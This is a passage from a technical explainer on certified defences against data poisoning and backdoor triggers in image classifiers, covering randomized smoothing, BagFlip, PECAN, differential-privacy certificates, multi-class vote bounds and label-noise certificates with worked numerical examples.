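For each vote, the defender adds noise with standard deviation σ to the training images and trains a model. They then add fresh noise with the same σ to the test image and record the model's label. The long list of pixels from the previous section now includes the test image, and the attacker moves the centre of the cloud by

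S = √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖² + ‖Ω‖²).

The rest of the calculation does not depend on which pixels come from training images, so S must satisfy the same bound as before. If the attacker puts one pattern δ in r training images and in the test image, then S = √(r + 1) · ‖δ‖ and the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < (σ / (2√(r + 1))) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The test image counts as one more poisoned image. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this lowers the permitted norm from 1.16 to 0.82 when r = 1, from 0.37 to 0.35 when r = 10, and by about half a percent when r = 100.

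The larger cost is in the votes. Each model now has to label a noisy image, and the noise must be independent of the model, so noise seeded with a hash is no longer enough. A defender can use a smaller standard deviation τ for the test image, in which case the condition is

(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²)/σ² + ‖Ω‖²/τ² < ¼ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))².

Halving the noise on the test image makes it count as much as four poisoned training images instead of one. With 100 poisoned images this barely affects the radius, so using less test noise may help overall if it makes the votes more decisive.

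This certificate guarantees that g(x + Ω, D + Δ) = g(x, D), which covers the direct effect of the trigger. The dataset D still contains the attacker's labels.

### Random changes to pixels and labels

Gaussian noise does not suit labels, because there is no label halfway between 1 and 5. Wang and colleagues instead used discrete noise, which works for anything with a finite number of possible values. If an entry has d possible values, the noise keeps its value with probability ρ and changes it to each of the others with probability

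(1 − ρ)/(d − 1).

For a label, d is the number of classes. With ten digits and ρ = 0.9, a label of 5 stays 5 in 90% of the noisy datasets and becomes each of the other digits in about 1.1%. A pixel with 256 brightness levels has d = 256, and the other 255 levels are equally likely, however far they are from the original.

Wang and colleagues put every training pixel, every training label and every test pixel in one list. For each vote they apply the noise to every entry independently, train a model on the noisy training data and ask it to label the noisy test image. If the smoothed classifier's radius is R, its prediction stays the same whenever

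‖δ₁‖₀ + ‖δ₂‖₀ + ‖δ₃‖₀ ≤ R,

where the terms count the altered training pixels, training labels and test pixels. All three draw on the same budget, and the attacker can divide it among them in any way.

The radius comes from the same kind of likelihood-ratio test as before. Wang and colleagues experimented with black-and-white images of two digits and ρ = 0.9, so each entry had only two possible values. Suppose the attacker alters one entry. The noisy entry shows the attacker's value in 10% of noisy copies of the clean data and in 90% of noisy copies of the altered data. The best test rejects the null hypothesis only when it sees that value, and then detects the attack nine times as often as it raises a false alarm. For p_A of at least 0.9, this gives

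β*(1 − p_A) = 1 − 9(1 − p_A),

which is more than one half if p_A is above about 0.944. With m altered entries, the highest likelihood ratio is 9ᵐ, and for m up to 6 the certificate requires

p_A > 1 − 1/(2 · 9ᵐ).

Two altered entries require a vote share above 0.994, and three require a share above 0.9993. The smallest standard backdoor alters three entries: one pixel in one training image, the label of that image and one pixel in the test image. If the attacker uses this one-pixel trigger and relabels r training images, 2r + 1 entries change. More noise lowers the required vote share. With ρ = 0.8, a share above 0.992 is enough for three entries, but a fifth of all the pixels and labels in each noisy dataset are wrong.

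Wang and colleagues' noise thus covers all the changes in a backdoor attack, but the certificate holds only if the attacker makes very few of them. Each noisy dataset contains every poisoned image, so each image the attacker adds increases the evidence of an attack.

### BagFlip and small random samples

One way to limit that evidence is to leave most of the training set out of each model. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, trained each model on a small random sample, or bag, and combined this with discrete noise. To produce one vote, they

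- draw k training examples at random, with repeats allowed
- randomly change the features and labels of those examples, as in the method of Wang and colleagues
- randomly change the features of the test input in the same way
- train a model on the noisy bag and record its label for the noisy test input.

The attacker may change up to s entries in each of up to r training examples, and up to s features of the test input. The defender chooses s and finds the largest r that the votes can certify. If the attacker may also change labels, a changed label counts as one of that example's s entries, and the defender adds noise to the labels too. Otherwise, the defender doesn't need to add noise to the labels.

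If the attacker has altered r of the n training examples, the number c of altered examples in a bag of k examples follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability r/n. When k is 100 and 1% of the training set is altered, a bag contains one altered example on average, and 37% of bags contain none.

Suppose the images are black and white, ρ = 0.8, and the attacker changes one pixel in each of 600 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and one pixel in the test image, leaving the labels unchanged. A bag with c altered examples has c + 1 altered pixels when the test image is included, and c is rarely more than three. Averaged over the possible bags, the best test misses the attack more than half the time if p_A is above about 0.956. If every model trained on the whole dataset, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, there would be 601 altered pixels to detect.

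The exact bound is harder to calculate than for either kind of randomness alone, because the number of possible noisy bags grows exponentially with the number of features. Zhang and colleagues grouped the bags by two numbers, c and t, where t is the difference between the number of entries in which the noisy sample disagrees with the clean data and the number in which it disagrees with the poisoned data. All bags with the same t have the same likelihood ratio, so the Neyman–Pearson argument needs only a manageable number of groups. The radius has no simple formula, so a binary search finds the largest r that can be certified.

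The calculation is also much faster if it skips bags with many altered examples and assumes that A loses all their votes. With bags of 150 examples and 0.5% of the data altered, only about one bag in 80,000 has more than six altered examples. On MNIST, this approximation cut the time to prepare a table of radii from 85 hours to 2. Training the 1,000 models took about 16 hours.

BagFlip gave much larger certificates than its predecessors on simple tasks. On MNIST images of 0s and 1s, Zhang and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 96.5% when the attacker may change one pixel in each of 1.5% of the training images and one pixel in the test image. Weber and colleagues' method could certify nothing at that level, even though its guarantee does not cover changes to the test image. However, BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors was almost zero on two tasks that tolerate less noise: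 CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour photographs, and EMBER, a malware-detection dataset.

### PECAN and certificates without random votes

A year later, the same researchers stopped using random noise. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) divided the training data into separate parts with a hash function and trained one model on each part. Inserting or deleting an example affects only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. This covers poisoned training data, including its labels, however large the changes to any one example.

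For the test input, Zhang and colleagues check each model separately with an existing method for certifying robustness to evasion. They use CROWN-IBP, which calculates bounds on a network's outputs that hold for every permitted change to its input. If the method proves that no trigger of the chosen size can change a model's answer, that answer counts as a certified vote. Otherwise the model abstains, because a trigger might change its vote to any label.

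Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the winning label, N₂ the number for the runner-up and N₃ the number of abstentions. Suppose the attacker inserts or deletes a total of r examples. The winner keeps at least N₁ − r votes. In the worst case, the runner-up gains all r corrupted models and every abstention, and ends with N₂ + N₃ + r. The winner is safe when

r ≤ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − b)/2,

where b is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. With 70 certified votes for the winner, 10 for the runner-up and 20 abstentions, the winner is safe against up to 20 insertions and deletions when b = 0. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so this covers 10 replaced examples. If the right-hand side is at least 0 but less than 1, the certificate covers a trigger on the test input but no changes to the training data.

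With three or more classes, the formula can give too large a radius because of how the runner-up is chosen. Zhang and colleagues choose it by all the models' votes, certified or not, and then count only its certified votes in N₂. Suppose A has 20 certified votes, B has 10 votes of which only 2 are certified, and C has 9 certified votes. B is the runner-up, and with ties going to A the formula gives a radius of (20 − 2 − 8)/2 = 5. But a trigger might turn B's 8 uncertified votes into votes for C, which would give C 17. Two inserted examples could then move two votes from A to C, and C would win by 19 to 18. The formula is safe if N₂ is instead the largest number of certified votes for any label other than the winner, which gives a radius of 1 in this example.

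PECAN uses no randomness, so sampling error cannot make a certificate wrong, and the defender can use the same models for any number of test inputs. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds in reverse, for a defender who has only the poisoned data and the marked test input. They report that calculating a certificate took seconds with PECAN and hours with BagFlip. In their tests, PECAN reduced the average success rate of Gu and colleagues' pixel-pattern attack from 90.24% to 0.67%, and that of an attack on malware detectors from 66.37% to 2.19%.

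The certificates differ in what they cover and in how they measure it.

| Method | Training inputs | Training labels | Test input | What the radius measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | covered | not covered | not covered | ℓ2 norm of all changes to training inputs |
| Gaussian noise on training and test images | covered | not covered | covered | ℓ2 norm of all changes to images |
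| Wang and colleagues | covered | covered | covered | number of altered entries |
| BagFlip | up to s changes per example | covered if the defender adds noise to them | up to s changes | number of altered training examples |
| PECAN | any change | any change | changes up to a chosen size | number of inserted and deleted examples |

### Differential privacy

BagFlip required a calculation designed for its combination of sampling and noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses a more general method based on differential privacy.

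A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs X and X′ and every event B,

P(M(X) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ B) + δ.

Here ε and δ are single numbers, unrelated to the noise εᵢ and the image changes δᵢ. In privacy research, neighbouring inputs are usually datasets that differ in one person's record. For a robustness certificate, each input is a training set together with a test image, and two inputs are neighbours if an attack within the permitted size could turn one into the other.

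Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. If the smoothed classifier gives label B 30% of the vote on the clean data, it gives B at most about 34% after any permitted attack, since e^0.1 × 0.30 + 0.01 ≈ 0.34.

A procedure usually satisfies the definition for many pairs (ε, δ), since a larger ε allows a smaller δ. The privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest δ that works for each ε. It is the quantity η(k) from the previous section with k = e^ε, for the worst permitted attack. The 2026 paper gives a proven method for converting between the profile and β* for the worst attack.

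Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the certificate. Label A wins after every permitted attack if

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1.

The two terms are the previous section's lower limits on the votes for A and on the votes for classes other than the runner-up, with k = e^ε. The best ε may be negative.

The theorem also allows the defender to divide the possible attacks into groups and calculate a profile for each. If the attacker can add or remove R examples in total, one group might contain all attacks with three additions and R − 3 removals. There are R + 1 such groups, and the condition must hold for every one. A single profile for all of them would use the worst group at each ε, so it might describe an attack more damaging than any possible one. Separate profiles avoid this and can certify more.

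### Combining randomness in training and at test time

The defender's procedure now has two stages. The first randomly produces a trained model, and the second adds noise to the test image. An attacker who changes both the training data and the test image leaves evidence in the output of both stages. The privacy loss measures this evidence as the logarithm of the ratio between the output's likelihoods with and without the attack. When the noise in the two stages is independent, their privacy losses add. The defender can therefore calculate each loss's distribution separately and use standard software to find the distribution of the sum, which gives the privacy profile of the whole procedure.

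With Gaussian noise in both stages, the sum is easy to work out by hand and gives the r + 1 rule above. Most other combinations have no such formula, including DP-SGD training followed by Gaussian noise on the test image. At each training step, DP-SGD selects a random batch of examples, limits how much any one of them can change the model and adds Gaussian noise to the total change. The limit applies regardless of an example's content or label, so the profile also covers changed labels. Adding the test-image noise as a second stage gives a joint certificate for all the changes in a backdoor attack.

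Theorem 5.1 deals with a case where a formula does exist. It combines noise on the test input with deep partition aggregation, a defence that splits the training set into N separate parts and trains a model on each. The paper treats the choice of model as random, with each of the N models equally likely to vote. Suppose that the attacker can alter at most R parts, and that the noise on the test input has the privacy profile δ_b(ε). The whole procedure then has the profile

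δ_c(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε).

The first term is the chance of choosing a model from an altered part. In the worst case, which the theorem assumes, such a model's training data reveals the attack with certainty. With the remaining probability, 1 − R/N, the model comes from an untouched part, and only the noise on the test input matters.

The theorem gives the same result in terms of statistical tests. Let f_b(α) be the smallest possible type II error when only the test input changes, taken over all permitted changes. For the whole procedure, the corresponding error is

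f_c(α) = (1 − R/N) · f_b(α / (1 − R/N)) if α ≤ 1 − R/N, and 0 otherwise.

The theorem counts each insertion, deletion or substitution as one change and assumes that it alters one part. But if a hash of each example's content assigns it to a part, a substitution can move the example to another part, which alters both. R/N is therefore best read as the share of parts that the attacker can alter.

As an example, take two classes, and suppose A gets 95% of the vote. The attacker can alter 10% of the parts and change the test image by an ℓ2 distance of half the noise level, or 0.5σ. For Gaussian noise on the test image,

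f_b(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 0.5).

The votes against A make up at most 5% of the total, so α = 0.05. In the worst case, all of these votes come from untouched parts, where they make up 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%, of the vote. A therefore has at least 94.4% of the vote in the untouched parts before the trigger appears. The calculation is then

1. Φ⁻¹(0.944) ≈ 1.59
2. 1.59 − 0.5 = 1.09
3. Φ(1.09) ≈ 0.86
4. 0.9 × 0.86 ≈ 0.78.

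After the attack, A has at least 78% of the vote. With two classes it needs only 50%, so the prediction is certified. A would keep at least 85% if the attacker altered only the training data, and about 87% if they altered only the test image.

By the same formula, if the attacker alters 10% of the parts, the certificate holds for changes to the test image of up to about 1.45σ, compared with 1.64σ if the training data were clean. If the attacker changes the test image by 0.5σ, the certificate holds with up to about 38% of the parts altered, compared with 45% if the test image were clean.

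## Why two-class bounds weaken when there are more classes

The two-class bound, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for Gaussian noise, treats all classes other than A as one class. This loses no information when there are only two classes. With more classes, the bound is still valid, because no single competing class can get more votes than all of them combined. However, it ignores how votes are split among those classes. If the votes are spread over many classes, the bound gives a smaller radius than the full vote distribution could support, or none at all.

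### What scattered votes are worth

The two-class bound guarantees that A keeps a majority, but to win, A only has to stay ahead of its strongest rival.

Suppose A gets 60% of the vote and nine other classes share the rest equally, with about 4.4% each. Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.253 and Φ⁻¹(0.044) is about −1.70. The two bounds are then

- two-class bound: 0.253σ, or about 0.25σ
- runner-up bound: (σ/2) · (0.253 + 1.70), or about 0.98σ.

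The runner-up bound is nearly four times as large as the two-class bound. If σ = 0.5 and the attacker brightens the corner pixel in 10 training images, the runner-up bound covers a change of about 39 brightness levels in each image, while the two-class bound covers about 10.

Now suppose A gets 45% of the vote and no other class gets more than 10%. The two-class bound uses only the fact that 55% of the votes went elsewhere. If they had all gone to B, B would already win, so the procedure has to abstain. The runner-up bound gives (σ/2) · (−0.126 + 1.282), or about 0.58σ.

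The table shows the same comparison for other values of p_A, with ten classes and the remaining votes shared equally among the nine rivals.

| p_A | Two-class bound | Runner-up bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | abstains | 0.45σ |
| 0.45 | abstains | 0.71σ |
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.98σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.78σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.69σ |

The choice of bound makes little difference when votes are nearly unanimous, and none when one rival class receives all the remaining votes. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, both bounds give 0.25σ, however many classes there are. If a digit classifier's votes are split only between 4 and 9, the runner-up bound is therefore no better than the two-class bound.

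More classes matter because the votes can scatter more widely. If A has 60% of the votes and the other classes share the rest equally, the runner-up bound is 0.55σ with three classes, 1.45σ with a hundred and 1.80σ with a thousand. The two-class bound is 0.25σ in every case.

Many researchers still use the two-class bound. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes it as a standard simplification, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces the problem to two classes for convenience. *RRISE* (2026) also uses the two-class radius. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses two-class certificates in its main text and derives tighter ones for several classes in an appendix.

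The two-class bound is attractive because the defender has to estimate only one probability. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) points out that the runner-up bound is never worse in principle, and is better only if p_A + p_B is less than 1. With a limited number of samples, estimating more probabilities makes each estimate more conservative, so the two-class bound sometimes gives the larger radius. The runner-up bound still did better in most of that paper's experiments.

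The gain from using the runner-up bound depends on how the votes are spread across classes. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) reports an average certified radius on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 of 0.50 with the two-class bound and 0.61 with the runner-up bound, a gain of 22%. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) reports only minor improvements, which came from inputs whose votes were spread over several classes and from inputs on which the two-class procedure had abstained.

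Both comparisons added noise to test images, not to training data. Predictions from models trained on very noisy data may well differ more often, and the runner-up bound would then help more. Weber and colleagues use this bound, taking p_A and p_B from the two labels with the most votes.

### The best radius that vote shares can give

The runner-up bound uses everything relevant in the vote. Weber and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 2, which applies when

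1 ≥ p_A + p_B ≥ 1 − (C − 2) · p_B,

where C is the number of classes. Suppose the two values satisfy this and an attack violates the condition of Theorem 1, β*(1 − p_A) + β*(p_B) > 1. Then there is a base learner that has these vote shares and whose smoothed prediction the attack can change. No method that knows only p_A and p_B can certify the prediction against that attack, because the defender's own learner might be this one.

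The requirement on p_A and p_B is mild because it only excludes values that the defender could improve by arithmetic. For example, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.2 add up to more than 1. If A has at least 90% of the vote, no rival can have more than 10%, so the defender can lower p_B to 0.1. The inequality on the right is equivalent to p_A + (C − 1) · p_B ≥ 1. With ten classes, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.01 violate it. Nine rivals with at most 1% each have at most 9% in total, so A must have at least 91% and the defender can raise p_A to 0.91.

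For Gaussian noise, the counterexample is easy to build. Measure the position t of each noisy dataset along the direction of the attacker's changes, in units of σ, with the original dataset at zero. The learner then chooses its label as follows:

- if t is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A), it returns A
- if t is greater than −Φ⁻¹(p_B), it returns B
- in between, it returns the other C − 2 labels equally often.

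In the ten-class example with p_A = 0.6, the cutoffs are at 0.253 and 1.70. On noisy copies of the original dataset, A gets 60% of the vote and each of the other nine labels, including B, gets 4.4%, so the learner matches the vote shares that the defender observed. If the attacker moves the data by 0.98σ toward B's region, A and B tie at 23.5%. Any further movement in that direction puts B ahead.

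The construction also works for other kinds of noise. The learner returns A wherever the best test with type I error 1 − p_A accepts the null hypothesis, and B wherever the best test with type I error p_B rejects it. After the attack, A's share is β*(1 − p_A) and B's is 1 − β*(p_B), so B is ahead when β*(1 − p_A) + β*(p_B) < 1. The last lines of the published proof mistakenly swap β and 1 − β, but the construction is sound.

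With two classes, C − 2 is zero and the requirement becomes p_A + p_B = 1. The two cutoffs then coincide, because −Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = Φ⁻¹(p_A), and no middle region remains. The learner is then the flat-boundary classifier that Cohen and colleagues used to show that nobody can improve the two-class bound from p_A alone. With more classes, a defender who knows only p_A still can't improve the bound, since one rival class might receive all the other votes.

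Even knowing the vote count for every class would not give a larger radius than the runner-up bound. The learner in the counterexample can divide its middle region among the other labels in any proportions, so it can match any count in which B comes second and still change its prediction at the same distance.

The defender cannot discard the votes for classes other than A and B, because the attack can turn them into votes for B. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, discarding them would leave A with about 82% of the remaining votes, and the two-class formula would give a radius of 0.91σ. The counterexample shows that this radius is too large, since a learner with these vote shares can change its prediction just beyond 0.58σ.

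Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study the same error in systems that discard low-confidence outputs before counting. In their example, the input is a single number, the noise has σ = 1, and a filter keeps a noisy value only if it is below −1, which counts for one label, or above 1, which counts for the other. If the input is −0.1, the labels get 18.4% and 13.6% of all the noisy values. The leading label has 57.6% of the values the filter keeps, which would give a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at zero, 0.1 away. The runner-up bound, applied to 18.4% and 13.6%, gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found actual label changes inside such inflated radii for a publicly released confidence filter.

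*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives a similar result for DP-SGD training, where the attacker may add or remove training examples. Its certificate cannot be improved without more information about how the trained models assign labels.

### What else a defender could find out

Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about the base learner than its vote shares. Researchers have tried several kinds of information, mostly for smoothing that adds noise to test images.

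One option is to measure the votes at other noise levels as well. The learner in the counterexample would have particular vote shares under each kind of noise, so if the real learner's shares differ, the defender can rule that counterexample out. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses additional noise distributions only to calculate the certificate, and the smoothed classifier still votes under a single one. Using a general form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the paper shows that the resulting bound is always at least as good as that of Cohen and colleagues.

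*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) shows that, for two classes, one more vote share, measured under a suitable second noise distribution, is enough in theory to give the tightest possible radius. For C classes, the method needs C − 1 more distributions and a vote share from each. Suitable distributions are hard to find. If some noise produced every input that the classifier labels A and no others, a 100% vote for A would reveal the whole region labeled A, but the defender would already have to know that region to design the noise. In practice, the paper uses only one additional vote share, even when there are many classes.

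*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) instead uses the gradient of the top-class probability, which measures how fast the vote changes as the input moves. For a given p_A, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary, which has the steepest possible gradient. If the measured gradient is shallower, the defender can rule out that case and certify a larger radius.

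Applying these ideas to poisoned training data would take a lot of computation. A second noise distribution would require training another collection of models, whereas for a test image it only requires running more noisy copies through a finished network. The gradient would have one component for each training pixel, and the defender would have to estimate its size from the votes of a limited number of trained models.

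*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit on how abruptly the classifier itself can change. In the counterexample, the learner switches labels at a sharp boundary. A network's output probabilities change more gradually, and its Lipschitz constant L is the greatest rate at which they can change as the input moves. If the smoothed classifier averages these probabilities instead of counting votes, the worst case is a ramp of width 1/L rather than a sharp step.

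The gain can be modest. Delattre and colleagues use L = 4 and σ = 0.12 in an illustration. With these values, when A's share is near one half, it can fall at a rate of up to 3.3 per unit of distance for a classifier with a sharp boundary, and up to 2.8 with the ramp, about 15% less. With more noise, the ramp becomes narrow compared with σ and the advantage disappears.

A valid certificate also needs a proven upper limit on L, and for ordinary networks the easily calculated limits are enormous. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues estimated a constant of 19 near the test inputs, but the proven limit was about 10 billion. For LiResNet, which is designed to have a small constant, the estimate was 4.8 and the proven limit was 6. Delattre and colleagues used estimated values in their experiments, so the larger radii they report are approximations, not guarantees.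 For a backdoor certificate, the defender would have to prove a limit on how fast the predictions change as the training images change, through every step of training.

### The cost of one changed label

So far, the number of classes has affected only the votes. If the attacker also relabels the marked images, the defender has to add noise to the labels, and the number of classes then affects the noise as well.

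Rosenfeld and colleagues change each training label with probability q, a single number unrelated to the vote share q(y | x, D). They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, to measure how much an attack changes the distribution of noisy labels.

Take a problem with two classes, 1 and 7, and suppose the attacker changes one label from 1 to 7. On noisy copies of the original data, this label is 1 with probability 1 − q and 7 with probability q. On noisy copies of the altered data, the probabilities are the other way round. The divergence is

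(1 − q) · log((1 − q)/q) + q · log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q),

using natural logarithms. Since the noise on each label is independent, r changed labels have r times this divergence. The prediction is certified if

r · (1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q) ≤ −½ · log(4p_A(1 − p_A)).

The right-hand side is the largest divergence the certificate allows, given the votes. With q = 0.3, each changed label adds 0.4 × log(2.33), or about 0.34, to the divergence. With p_A = 0.99, the limit is 1.61, so the certificate covers four changed labels.

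With C classes, the noise replaces a label with one of the C − 1 others, each with probability q/(C − 1). If the attacker changes a 1 to a 5, only the probabilities of 1 and 5 differ between the original and the altered data, so the other labels contribute nothing to the divergence. What remains is

(1 − q) · log((1 − q)(C − 1)/q) + (q/(C − 1)) · log(q/((1 − q)(C − 1))).

The two logarithms have the same size and opposite signs, which simplifies the divergence per changed label to

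(1 − q − q/(C − 1)) · log((1 − q)(C − 1)/q).

This agrees with the formula in Appendix B of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and setting C = 2 recovers the two-class version. With ten classes and q = 0.3, the formula gives 0.667 × log(21), or about 2.03, which is six times the two-class value. The limit set by the votes at p_A = 0.99 is still only 1.61, so the certificate does not cover even one changed label.

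With ten classes, the noise still changes 30% of the labels, but it spreads them over nine alternatives. A true 1 therefore becomes a 5 in only 3.3% of noisy datasets, compared with 30% when 1 and 5 are the only classes. If the attacker has changed the label to 5, a 5 appears in 70% of them. Seeing a 5 there is thus 21 times as likely after the attack, compared with 2.3 times with two classes. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of classes and is about 5.4 with a thousand classes.

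A defender cannot avoid this by swapping labels only within small groups of similar classes. If the attacker moved an example to a label outside its group, the example would never have that label in noisy copies of the original data, so noisy copies of the poisoned data could be told apart from them with certainty.

### Separate vote shares for the label certificate

The formula in Appendix B changes the divergence for several classes but keeps the two-class expression on the right-hand side. Khilji and colleagues give an expression that uses separate values of p_A and p_B for the divergence that the votes can tolerate:

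−log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2√(p_A · p_B)).

It is the smallest divergence at which an attack could make the shares of A and B equal. An attack reaches this minimum by moving both shares to a common value proportional to √(p_A · p_B) and rescaling the other classes' shares so that the total is still 1. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the expression reduces to the one Rosenfeld and colleagues used.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses an equivalent formula for Gaussian noise on test images. In the earlier example with p_A = 0.6 and nine equal rivals, this formula gives a radius of 0.87σ, below the 0.98σ from the best test.

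Using the separate shares helps somewhat for labels. If p_A = 0.99 and nine rival classes share the remaining 1% equally, the vote can withstand a divergence of 2.59 instead of 1.61. Each changed label adds 2.03, so the vote can withstand one changed label but not two.

Part of the problem is that divergence is a crude measure of an attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe an exact calculation based on the best statistical test. In the two-class case, they found that it certifies about twice as many changed labels as the divergence bound for the same vote share. The table gives the number of changed labels covered at q = 0.3 and p_A = 0.99, with the remaining votes split equally among the other classes.

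| Method | Two classes | Ten classes, two-class bound | Ten classes, runner-up bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Best test | 7 | 1 | 1 |

With a thousand classes, the runner-up bound makes a larger difference. Under the best test, the two-class bound requires a vote share above 99.97% to cover a single changed label. The runner-up bound can cover the same change with a share of 99% if the remaining votes are spread equally over the other 999 classes. The attack could reduce A's share to 29%, but even then it could not raise any rival above about 2.3%.

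In Appendix B, Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier that scores each class and returns the one with the highest score. For each rival, they calculate a limit on how often the noisy labels make that rival outscore A, and base the certificate on the rival with the highest limit. This shows that A would still win a head-to-head comparison with any other class, but a class that wins all these comparisons does not always have the most votes. Suppose B scores highest in 45% of noisy datasets, C in another 45% and A in 10%, and A comes second whenever it does not come first. A then outscores each rival in 55% of the datasets but gets only 10% of the vote.

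The certificate is valid for a classifier that returns the head-to-head winner. To certify that label A has the most votes instead, a defender can add up the limits on how often each rival outscores A. If each of nine rivals outscores A at most 0.1% of the time, the limits add up to 0.9%, so A gets at least 99.1% of the vote.

### Triggers with changed labels

The divergence formula makes it easy to combine noise on images with noise on labels, because the divergences of independent noise add up. Gaussian noise contributes S²/(2σ²), where S is the total ℓ2 distance that the attacker moves the training images. If the attacker also changes r labels, the total divergence is

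S²/(2σ²) + r · (1 − q − q/(C − 1)) · log((1 − q)(C − 1)/q).

The prediction is certified if this is less than the limit set by the votes. In the digit example, the certificate compares the poisoned data with a dataset in which the copied 1s have dark corners and their correct labels. It therefore covers label changes, which Weber and colleagues' certificate does not. To also cover the trigger on the test image, the defender adds noise to that image and includes another Gaussian term.

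With σ = 0.5, q = 0.3, p_A = 0.99 and two classes, the certificate covers either one relabelled image with a pattern of norm up to 0.80, or four relabelled images with a pattern of norm 0.18 in each. With ten classes and the remaining votes split equally among the other nine, it covers only one relabelled image, with a pattern of norm up to 0.53. Two changed labels exceed the limit even if the attacker alters no pixels.

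A defender could respond by adding more label noise. Ten classes leave more room to increase q, because the labels carry some information until the noise changes 90% of them, whereas two-class labels become useless for training at 50%. At q = 0.685, the divergence per changed label returns to the two-class value of 0.34. A true 1 then keeps its label 31.5% of the time and becomes each of the other digits only 7.6% of the time, so the correct label is still the most common one.

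Raising q from 0.3 to 0.685 lowers the p_A needed to cover one changed label from 99.6% to 85%, according to the divergence formula with the two-class expression for the votes. If the votes remained at 99% at the higher q, the certificate would again cover four changed labels, or seven with the runner-up version.

But the votes are unlikely to stay at 99% when more than two thirds of the labels are wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how much label noise lowers accuracy on the version of MNIST with only 1s and 7s, which has 13,007 training images. The table shows their certified accuracy.

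| Label noise (q) | 1 changed label | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| 0.4 | 86.6% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.45 | 78.6% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% |
| 0.475 | 72.9% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

More noise helped only against large attacks. Increasing q from 0.3 to 0.475 raised certified accuracy by 23 percentage points at 2,000 changed labels, but lowered it by 21 points at one changed label. A classifier that always predicted the same class would have a certified accuracy of about 50% at any attack size, so some of the protection against large attacks is worth little.

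Harder tasks tolerated less noise. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a high noise level q reduced predictions almost to chance. With q = 0.12, at least half of the test images were correctly labelled and certified against up to 175 changed labels. On Dogfish, they certified 81.3% accuracy against 23 changed labels, using a q of only 0.0001. They concluded that a defender should use less label noise when changed labels mislead the classifier more easily. Adding noise is therefore least practical on tasks that are already hard to certify.

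The certificate covered 175 changed labels on CIFAR-10, but at most one in the example with a 99% vote, because the CIFAR-10 votes were far more certain. At q = 0.12, each changed label adds 3.63 to the divergence, so covering 175 of them requires that fewer than one noisy dataset in 10⁵⁵² favour the rival class. Rosenfeld and colleagues could prove such extreme probabilities because their classifier is linear and they calculated the limits without sampling. A defender who trains neural networks on noisy datasets has to estimate p_A and p_B from perhaps a thousand votes, which is far too few to establish probabilities that extreme.

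## Estimating the radius from a limited number of trained models

To estimate p_A and p_B for a neural network, a defender trains a limited number of models, treats their votes as a random sample and calculates confidence bounds on the true vote shares. The resulting certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender sets in advance.

### Training and voting in RAB

Weber and colleagues train the models once and then use them for every test image. The training procedure takes the possibly poisoned dataset, the noise level σ and the number of models N. For each model, the defender

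1. adds separate Gaussian noise to every training image and leaves the labels alone
2. trains the model on the noisy dataset
3. calculates a hash of the finished model file, uses it as the seed for one more noise image, and stores that noise image with the model.

To label a test image, the defender also needs the assumed limits on the trigger's norm and on the number r of poisoned images. The defender then

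1. adds each model's stored noise to the test image and records the label the model gives
2. counts the votes and finds the two labels with the most
3. calculates a lower limit p_A for the first label and an upper limit p_B for the second
4. if p_A is larger than p_B, calculates the radius (σ/(2√r)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))
5. returns the label and the radius if the radius is at least the assumed norm, and otherwise abstains.

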